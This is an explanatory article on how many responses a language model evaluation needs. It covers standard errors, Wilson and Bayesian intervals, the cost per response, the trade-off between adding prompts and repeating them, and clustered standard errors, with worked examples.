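# How many responses a language model evaluation needs before its conclusions can be trusted

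## What does each extra response tell a tester, and what does it cost?

To evaluate a language model, a tester gives it a set of inputs and scores its responses. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue the text they receive, and companies sell them as chatbots, programming assistants and research tools. A developer might run an evaluation to check whether a new version writes better code than the old one, and a government institute might run one to check whether a model would help a criminal break into a computer network.

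An evaluation gives a model *prompts*, which are questions, requests or tasks, and the model produces a *response* to each. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that can act over many steps by running programs, searching the web or editing files. For an agent, one response is one complete run at a task. A *judge*, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores each response, often as pass or fail. The score for the whole evaluation is usually the average of these scores.

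A tester usually wants to know the average over all the prompts they might have used, not just the ones they did. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends treating the prompts as a sample from an unseen "question universe" and estimating the average over that universe. Five hundred programming problems, for example, stand in for all the problems of that kind. The tester can therefore only estimate the *rate*, meaning the long-run share of responses that show the outcome. The estimate can be wrong because the tester happened to pick easy or hard prompts, or because the model happened to respond well or badly to them.

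### Why one prompt gets different responses

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how it generates each one. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a pseudo-random draw picks the next token. The model then computes new scores from the text including that token, so one unusual draw early on can lead to a different argument or, for an agent, a different action. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

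In practice, a model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make its output identical every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

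The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number it handles at once, which the tester can't control, affects the order in which it adds. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference is enough to change which one ranks higher.

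These hardware effects can be large. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The difference is partly because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. More precise arithmetic removed nearly all of the variation.

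A tester can remove this randomness, but the model then responds more slowly. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations and got 1,000 identical responses, though a separate speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Exact repetition helps an engineer find a bug, but it doesn't help a tester estimate a rate, because a thousand identical responses contain no more information than one.

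Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what a test measures. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a programming agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. If customers will use the agent at temperature 1, the score at temperature 0 doesn't measure the performance they will get.

An agent's results also vary with the environment it acts on. Web pages change, databases gain rows, and a slow connection can cut a step short. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the pseudo-random draw does not prevent any of these changes. The judge's scores may vary too, particularly when the judge is a language model, and ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* counts the evaluation procedure among the sources of randomness.

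Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much programming agents' scores vary between runs. They tested twelve combinations of model, temperature and supporting software on 500 software repair tasks, running each combination through the whole set ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Each agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points across the ten passes. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Scores vary much more on a single task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third.

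### What 100 responses show

Suppose a tester draws 100 unrelated prompts, collects one response to each, and finds that 80 pass. The natural estimate of the pass rate is 80%, but a second tester with 100 fresh prompts might well get 76% or 83%. The *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically fall from the long-run pass rate through chance alone.

It comes from a short calculation. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. If the rate is *p*, a single mark has variance *p*(1 − *p*), here 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and so a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging *n* independent marks divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*:

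standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from about 72% to 88%. Over many repeated tests, intervals built this way should contain the true rate about 95 times in 100, but in small tests they contain it less often. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method below a few hundred data points. If all 100 responses had passed, for example, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying certainty that the model never fails.

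Each extra response adds less precision than the one before. With a true rate of 80%, the tenth response lowers the standard error from 13.3 to 12.6 percentage points, while the 101st lowers it from 4.00 to 3.98. Precision grows with the square root of the number of responses, so halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many responses.

### Four conclusions a tester may want

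Whether 72% to 88% is good enough depends on what the tester hopes to conclude.

- To state a rate, the tester needs enough responses to shrink the interval to a width the decision can bear, which for a rate near 80% and a margin of 5 points either way means about 250.
- To show a difference between two models, the tester usually needs more, because both scores carry chance error and the gap between them may be only 2 or 3 points.
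- To support the absence of a failure, the number must grow with the rarity of the failure, since 1,000 responses would show no sign of a fault that strikes once in 10,000 about nine times out of ten.
- To find the limit of a capability, the tester has to put more into each attempt, through better prompts, better tools and a larger token budget, because repeating a weak attempt only measures the weak attempt more precisely.

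A set of responses that serves one of these purposes well may be nearly useless for another. The 100 responses above would be plenty to distinguish a model that passes 80% of the time from one that passes 40%, but a tester would learn very little from them about a fault that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

### The price of a response

Some of the most complete public accounts of cost come from agent testing. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring rules. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

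The cost per response varies widely around the average. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one full pass through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. The leaderboard page, *GAIA Benchmark*, lists 165 questions, so that is about $17 per response. The cheapest entry on the same page cost $4.97 for all 165, or 3 cents each. Each response gives the tester one mark whatever its price, and at equal pass rates an expensive mark narrows the interval no more than a cheap one.

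The leaderboard's dollar figures are probably somewhat too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the leaderboard's software had counted some calls to the models twice. Across 133 runs that Liu checked, the reported cost was 36.5% higher than the corrected cost. The maintainers confirmed the error and put a notice on the benchmark pages. Liu's sample did not include GAIA. If the same overstatement applied to the full $40,000, the average would fall from $1.84 to about $1.35.

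Most of the bill is usually for generating responses, which providers price by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A short exchange with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 5.6 cents. Agents cost more because the model normally rereads the conversation so far at every step. A run that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $4.80 at those prices. If nine tenths of the tokens read came from stored text, for which Anthropic charges $0.20 per million, the run would cost about $1.30.

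The cost of a response depends as much on the model's effort setting as on its list price. Many models have such a setting, which controls how much they write while reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that Claude Fable 5.1 produced eleven times as much output at the highest setting as at the lowest. The highest setting cost $3.76 per task and scored 66 on the firm's index, while the next one down cost $2.72 and scored 65.

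Judging a response can cost almost nothing, or it can cost more than generating the response. Running unit tests on a piece of code costs very little. Grading is much more expensive in PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce published machine learning research. According to Hugging Face, one attempt at a paper costs $400, and grading it with a small model costs $66. Using a stronger model would raise the grading cost to about $830, twice the cost of the attempt.

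Extra responses also take time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model took 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort and 3.1 minutes at low effort. At maximum effort, 100 tasks would take 32 hours if run one after another. Long office tasks are slower still. Artificial Analysis (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.8 at 24.1 minutes per task and its successor, Opus 5, at roughly 50% more. Running tasks in parallel removes most of the delay, but the charge for tokens stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time from weeks to hours by spreading their runs over hundreds of rented machines. The delay returns whenever a tester has to see one result before choosing what to run next.

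The table shows these prices alongside the example of a model that passes 80% of the time. The price of a long office task comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

| Kind of response | Cost of one | 100 responses (±7.8 points) | 400 responses (±3.9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short exchange at Claude Fable 5.2 prices (Anthropic) | $0.056 | $5.60 | $22.40 |
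| Average leaderboard agent run (Kapoor and colleagues) | $1.84 | $184 | $736 |
| Index task, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis) | $6.24 | $624 | $2,496 |
| GAIA question at the top price (Hugging Face) | $17.15 | $1,715 | $6,858 |
| Long office task, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort (The Decoder) | $17.79 | $1,779 | $7,116 |
| PaperBench attempt with the cheaper judge (Hugging Face) | $466 | $46,600 | $186,400 |

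The last row is hypothetical, since PaperBench contains only 20 papers.

### The cost of building the test

None of these figures includes the work that comes before the first response. Someone has to write the prompts, decide what counts as a pass, and build the software that runs the tests and records the results. For GDP.pdf, a test of how well models read professional documents, experts wrote 1,275 grading criteria for 100 documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week. Their shared software cut that to hours, but building the part that manages the rented machines was itself a significant engineering project.

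An evaluation's total cost is thus a fixed sum plus the number of responses times the price per response. Repetition multiplies only the second part. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, without anyone having to write new tasks.

Engineering that reduces the number of responses needed adds to the fixed cost of an evaluation but lowers the rest. Suppose a week of an engineer's time costs $4,000. The same money buys about 71,000 of the short exchanges in the table, 2,200 average agent runs, or 225 long office tasks. To pay for itself, a week of engineering has to save at least that many responses, which is hard for short exchanges but fairly easy for long office tasks.

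## How many responses does it take to measure a success or failure rate?

The standard error of 4 points for 80 passes in 100 comes from a formula that holds for any pass rate *p* and any number *n* of independent responses. Each mark is 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

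Variances of independent marks add, so the number of passes has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number of passes by *n* gives the measured rate, and it divides the variance by *n*². The measured rate therefore has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many responses, and making it a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many. The table gives the figures for a model that passes 80% of the time, with costs based on the average of $1.84 that Kapoor and colleagues paid per agent run.

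| Responses | Standard error | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 80% ± 7.8 points | $184 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 80% ± 2.5 points | $1,840 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 80% ± 0.8 points | $18,400 |

Going from 1,000 responses to 10,000 adds $16,560 to the bill and takes 1.7 points off the margin.

A tester can also rearrange the formula to find how many responses a test needs. For a margin of *m* on either side, the number is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*². A margin of 5 points takes 385 responses if the rate is 50%, 246 if it is 80%, and 73 if it is 95%. The tester doesn't know the rate in advance, but can estimate it from an earlier model or assume 50%, which gives the largest number. The figure of 73 is less reliable than it looks, because a test of that size would produce only three or four failures.

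The derivation assumes that the marks are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling repeated responses to the same prompt breaks this assumption, as the next section discusses. For judges that award partial credit, Miller calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the observed scores by √*n*. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula for such scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide. If 100 responses all scored 0.8, their standard deviation would be zero, but the pass/fail formula would still give a standard error of 4 points.

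### Why rare outcomes cost more

A margin of 5 points is useless for a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses. The tester needs an error that is small compared with the rate itself, so the relevant quantity is the standard error divided by *p*:

relative error = √((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*) when *p* is small.

At a failure rate of *p*, a tester can expect to see *np* failures in *n* responses. The precision of the measured rate depends almost entirely on that count, and a hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), a tutorial on estimating small probabilities, gives the required number of responses as 1/(*p* × error²), which is 100/*p* for a relative error of 10%.

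The 100/*p* rule gives about 10,000 responses for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 100,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 100,000 it gives ten million, which would cost $560,000 for short exchanges at 5.6 cents each and $18.4 million for average agent runs. The rule's 10% error is only one standard error, so the 95% interval would still run from about 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 100,000 responses. Greater precision quickly becomes impractical. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) calculates that measuring a rate of one in a million to within 1% takes ten billion samples.

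Many decisions need much less precision than this. Observing ten failures takes about 10/*p* responses, a tenth as many, and gives a relative error of 32%. If a tester found 10 failures in a million responses, a 95% interval would run from about 5 to 18 per million, which may be enough to decide whether to release a model. Methods that search for failures can also need fewer than 100/*p* responses, but they require more engineering work, which a later section discusses.

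A high pass rate can hide the same problem. A model that passes 990 of 1,000 prompts has a measured pass rate of 99% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which looks precise. But its measured failure rate is 1% with the same standard error, so the standard error is over 30% of the failure rate.

### Why the usual interval fails in small tests

The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is called the normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

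The approximation is poor with few responses, or with a rate near 0 or 1. The number of passes is always a whole number, so the measured rate moves in jumps, and the curve is lopsided because no rate can exceed 100%. The tester also has to use the measured rate in the standard error formula, since the true rate is unknown. A lucky result therefore makes the interval both too high and too narrow.

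Suppose a model's true pass rate is 95% and many testers each collect 30 responses. About 21% of them will see 30 passes, calculate a standard error of zero, and report an interval from 100% to 100%. A few others will see so many failures that their intervals fall entirely below 95%. Only 78% of the testers' 95% intervals will contain the true rate. Statisticians call this percentage the interval's *coverage*.

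Larger tests can have the same problem when failures are rare. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that the coverage for a true rate of 0.5% was 94.5% with 591 responses and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from tests that find exactly one failure, about 15% of all tests. The interval around one failure reaches 0.5006% with 591 responses, which just includes the true rate, but only 0.4997% with 592, which excludes it.

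Textbooks often allow the normal interval if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found this rule unreliable too. With 40 responses and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but the interval's coverage is only 91.9%.

### An example with 29 passes in 30

Suppose a model passes 29 prompts out of 30, a measured rate of 96.7%. The standard error is √(0.967 × 0.033/30), or 3.3 points, and the normal interval runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. The top end is impossible, and cutting it off at 100% doesn't fix the bottom end, which is too high.

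The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the measured one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the result. If the true rate were 85%, the standard error would be 6.5 points and the result would be 1.8 standard errors away, so 85% stays in. If the true rate were 80%, the result would be 2.3 standard errors away, so 80% is out. Solving for the two ends with *k* passes gives

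(*k* + 1.92)/(*n* + 3.84) ± 1.96/(*n* + 3.84) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96).

For 29 passes in 30, the interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. Its centre is the pass rate after adding 1.92 imaginary passes and 1.92 imaginary failures. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, simplified this for beginners by adding two passes and two failures, then using the normal formula. Here that gives 81.6% to 100.7%, which has a better lower limit but an upper limit that is still slightly too high.

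The Bayesian alternative is a credible interval from a Beta-Binomial model. It starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of 29 passes and one failure is proportional to *p*²⁹(1 − *p*). Combining this with the uniform prior gives a Beta distribution with parameters 30 (passes plus one) and 2 (failures plus one). Removing 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 83.3% to 99.2%. The same distribution also gives other probabilities, such as an 83% chance that the true rate is above 90%.

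| Method | 95% interval for 29 passes in 30 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.2% to 103.1% |
| Bootstrap | 90.0% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| Beta-Binomial, uniform prior | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson ("exact") | 82.8% to 99.9% |

The bootstrap draws many new samples of 30, with replacement, from the 30 marks already collected and takes the middle 95% of their averages as the interval. It does badly here because only one of the original marks is a failure, so 36% of the new samples contain none. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities to guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, so it is usually wider than necessary.

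### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true pass rates. They drew 100 rates evenly from 0 to 100% and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts. At 100 prompts, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals also fell short, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, even with only 3 prompts.

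Agresti and Coull had obtained nearly the same result by exact calculation, again averaging over all true rates from 0 to 100%:

| Responses | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single pass rate. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because the true rates were drawn from the uniform distribution that this interval assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. They therefore repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around particular values. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small tests, but the problem faded fairly quickly with more data.

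Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 texts and found that the normal interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes the Wilson interval for agents that operate a computer, where a tester may have only a few runs.

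The Wilson interval has its own weakness when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. Agresti and Coull found that its coverage falls to about 84% with 100 responses and a true pass rate of about 99.8%. Such dips affect only a tiny part of the range, but a very reliable model's pass rate would be in that part. The Clopper-Pearson interval is safer there, but wider.

### When the normal interval is good enough

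Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations with many questions, and regards the bootstrap as unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works with thousands of prompts. They deliberately give no exact cutoff, because how many prompts are enough depends on the evaluation.

The normal and Wilson intervals converge as tests grow. Anglin compares them for a text classifier that finds 88% of the relevant cases. With 30 cases, the normal interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%, a gap of about 4 points at each end. With 300 cases, the gap is half a point. Engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, simulated a model with 70% accuracy on 200 inputs, with five responses to each. The normal interval covered the true accuracy 94.7% of the time, and a bootstrap that resampled whole inputs covered it 95.2% of the time. Even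 the bootstrap therefore works well when passes and failures are both plentiful.

But thousands of prompts are not enough if failures are rare. If a safety test finds 3 harmful responses in 3,000, the normal interval runs from just below zero to 0.21%, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.03% to 0.29%. A tester who used the normal interval would understate the plausible worst case by more than a quarter. The number to check before using the normal interval is therefore the number of passes or failures, whichever is smaller.

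There is little reason to risk using the normal interval, since the Wilson interval needs no extra responses and almost no engineering. Standard statistical software includes it, and even the slowest Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues timed took only 200 milliseconds. The Wilson interval isn't always wider, either. For 80 passes in 100, it runs from 71.1% to 86.7%, slightly narrower than the normal interval.

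### What an error bar shows

Published charts often show uncertainty as a bar around each score, but the bar may show one standard error on either side of the score or a 95% interval. For 80 passes in 100, the standard error bar runs from 76% to 84%, about half the width of the 95% interval. In a large test, the shorter bar contains the true rate about 68% of the time. That figure can be lower in a small test. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives 58% for an average of three measurements.

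In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that readers treat standard error bars as near-certain limits, even though they are shorter than 95% confidence intervals. According to Arawjo, when AI companies plot error bars at all, they mostly plot standard errors and often don't label them. Scale AI, for example, gave scores with an unexplained "±". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was the only one Arawjo found that plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, along with the number of questions, so that readers can calculate the interval themselves.

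A ± figure can badly mislead readers about the size of a test if the report doesn't say whether it is a 95% margin or a standard error. Suppose a company reports a score of 80% ± 2.5 points. If the 2.5 points are a 95% margin, the result is as precise as one from about 980 independent responses. If they are one standard error, the result is only as precise as one from 256 independent responses, and the 95% margin is 4.9 points.

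## Is it better to add prompts or to repeat the same ones?

A tester who has 200 prompts and wants 800 responses can use each prompt four times, or find 600 more prompts and use all 800 once. Both plans produce 800 scores, but the standard error formula for independent responses applies only to the second. Four responses to the same prompt aren't independent, because if the prompt is hard, all four will probably fail.

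The score depends on which prompts the tester happened to draw and how the model happened to respond to them. The *prompt variance* is the variance of the model's pass rate across prompts. The *response variance* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all prompts, where *p* is the model's pass rate on each prompt.

Suppose the tester draws *m* prompts at random and collects *k* responses to each. The average mark on one prompt misses the model's long-run rate partly because that prompt is unusually easy or hard, which contributes the prompt variance. It also misses because the *k* responses were lucky or unlucky, which contributes the response variance divided by *k*. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Averaging over *m* independent prompts divides the total by *m*:

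variance of the score = prompt variance/*m* + response variance/(*mk*).

New prompts shrink both terms, while repeats shrink only the response variance term.

Suppose a model has a prompt variance of 0.04 and a response variance of 0.17. The two variances always add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall pass rate, because one response to one random prompt either passes or fails. Here they add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3, so the overall pass rate could be 70%. The table compares different plans for collecting 800 responses from this model. The last column gives the number of independent responses that would be equally precise.

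| Prompts | Responses to each | Standard error | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1.6 points | 800 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.8 points | 672 |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0 points | 509 |
| 100 | 8 | 2.5 points | 343 |
| 40 | 20 | 3.5 points | 173 |

Repeats still help a tester who can't get more than 200 prompts. One response per prompt gives a standard error of 3.2 points, and four give 2.0. But no number of repeats will bring it below 1.4 points, the amount that prompt variance alone contributes.

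Miller brought this calculation to language model evaluation in November 2024. Miller's example assumes that a prompt's pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which makes the prompt variance 1/12 and the response variance 1/6. Compared with one response per prompt, two responses then cut the variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises repeating until the response variance divided by the number of responses per prompt is much smaller than the prompt variance, since further repeats barely reduce the variance of the score.

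Some testers set the temperature to 0 to get rid of the response variance. Miller warns that this can turn it into prompt variance. In a true/false test, a prompt that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a prompt at 40% becomes one it always gets wrong. In Miller's example, the prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating prompts can't reduce it. If the model answers with a single token and the provider reveals token probabilities, it is better to score each prompt by the probability of the correct token. This removes the response variance and needs only one response per prompt.

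### Estimating the two variances

A small pilot with two responses to each prompt is enough for a rough estimate of the response variance and the prompt variance. The response variance is half the share of prompts on which the two responses disagree. If 34% of prompts get one pass and one failure, the response variance is 0.17. Subtracting this from *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall pass rate, gives the prompt variance.

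Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, recommend a pilot of two or three runs. They tested such pilots by estimating the ratio of response variance to prompt variance from half of their problems and comparing it with the ratio in the other half. With two runs, the estimate was off by about 0.25 on average, when the typical ratio was only 0.34, but choosing the number of repeats doesn't require much accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, fit a fuller statistical model that splits the variance and also estimates each item's difficulty.

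### When new prompts cost money

The comparison of 800 prompts with 200 treats prompts as free, but writing and checking a prompt can cost far more than a response.

With a fixed budget, the number of prompts the tester can afford is

*m* = budget/(cost of a prompt + *k* × cost of a response).

Putting this into the variance formula gives

variance = (prompt variance + response variance/*k*) × (cost of a prompt + *k* × cost of a response)/budget.

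When the brackets are multiplied out, only two of the four terms depend on *k*. One is *k* × prompt variance × cost of a response, which grows as the tester adds repeats. The other is response variance × cost of a prompt/*k*, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best *k* = √((cost of a prompt/cost of a response) × (response variance/prompt variance)).

In the example above, the response variance is 4.25 times the prompt variance. If a prompt costs 20 times as much as a response, the best number of repeats for each prompt is √(20 × 4.25), or about nine. The table shows what a tester would get for $5,800 if each prompt cost $20 and each response cost $1.

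| Responses to each prompt | Prompts | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 276 | 2.8 points |
| 4 | 241 | 964 | 1.9 points |
| 9 | 200 | 1,800 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 145 | 2,900 | 1.8 points |
| 40 | 96 | 3,840 | 2.1 points |

Any number of repeats from four to twenty gives nearly the same precision, so a rough pilot is enough to choose the number. The only clearly bad choice in the table is asking each expensive prompt just once.

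The price of a response matters as much as the price of a prompt. Suppose an expert charges $50 to write and check each prompt, and the variances are the same as before. If a response is a short exchange costing 5.6 cents, the best number of repeats is about 62. If it is a long office task costing $17.79, the best number is three or four. If the prompts already exist and cost nothing, the formula gives zero, which in practice means collecting one response per prompt until the prompts run out.

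Rules of this kind are older than language models. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) credits Bodoff and Li with deriving cost-based rules for tests of search systems.

### Prompt and response variance on real benchmarks

The example has more response variance than prompt variance, but real benchmarks often have more prompt variance. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 15,840 runs. The median model had a prompt variance of about 0.18 and a response variance of about 0.05. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so repeats had little chance variation to average out.

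With those variances, 800 prompts asked once would give a standard error of 1.7 points, and 200 prompts asked four times each would give 3.1. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model whose results varied most between runs. If a problem costs 20 times as much as a run, the best number of repeats is about two rather than nine. Two runs per problem are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. Zhou and colleagues put this threshold at 3.5 times, where the formula rises above 1, but a tester can't run a problem a fractional number of times.

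These numbers apply to one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues expect repeats to matter more at higher temperatures, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of using the same number of model calls on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the score. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls on new questions first, then on new wordings.

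*GYROval* (2026) gives a third example. In a statistical model that Žatuchin fitted to evaluation data, going from one repeat to 20 raised the reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. A test with no measurement error would have a coefficient of 1.

Zhang, Cai and Chen put more weight on repeats, concluding in *Beyond the Singular* that several responses per prompt improve the estimate of a benchmark score. By the variance formula, extra responses to the same prompts always reduce the variance if the model's answers vary, but the same number of responses to new prompts would reduce it more.

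Repeats can also help a tester calculate a narrower interval. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreements between runs on the same task to set an upper limit on the error, so the interval shrinks when the runs agree. The paper compared this method with uniform random sampling on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, at 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations. The method's median interval was 30.6% narrower, a reduction that would otherwise take about twice as many responses.

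### Prompts that come in groups

Different prompts may not be independent either. A reading test often asks many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Statisticians call a group of related questions like these a *cluster*.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for these tests. The calculation starts with each question's deviation, meaning its score minus the overall average. The ordinary formula squares each deviation and then adds up the squares. The clustered formula adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring:

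clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of deviations in the cluster)²),

where *n* is the total number of questions. Suppose the average score is 80% and a model passes all four questions about a passage. Each deviation is 0.2. Squared separately, they contribute 4 × 0.2² = 0.16, but as a cluster they contribute (4 × 0.2)² = 0.64. If the model passes some questions and fails others, the deviations partly cancel and the cluster contributes less.

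The correction can be large. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error is three times as large as it would be if the questions were independent, so they give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. Adding ten questions about an existing passage may therefore help much less than adding a few new passages.

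Repeated responses to one prompt are a cluster too. The simplest correct method is to average the responses to each prompt, then calculate the standard error by treating each average as a single mark. A tester who pooled the 800 responses from 200 prompts would report a standard error of 1.6 points when the right figure is 2.0. The mistake is worse on programming problems because responses to the same problem are so alike. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations based on three of their models and found that 95% intervals calculated from pooled responses contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

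### When repeating is the only remedy

Sometimes the test contains every prompt of interest. A company might have a list of 200 requests that its customer service model has to handle, and want to know how often it handles them correctly. No prompts were sampled, so the prompt variance drops out and only response variance/(*mk*) is left. Extra responses to the same prompts then reduce the error as much as the same number of new independent marks would. In the example, one response to each of the 200 prompts gives a standard error of 2.9 points, and four responses to each give 1.5.

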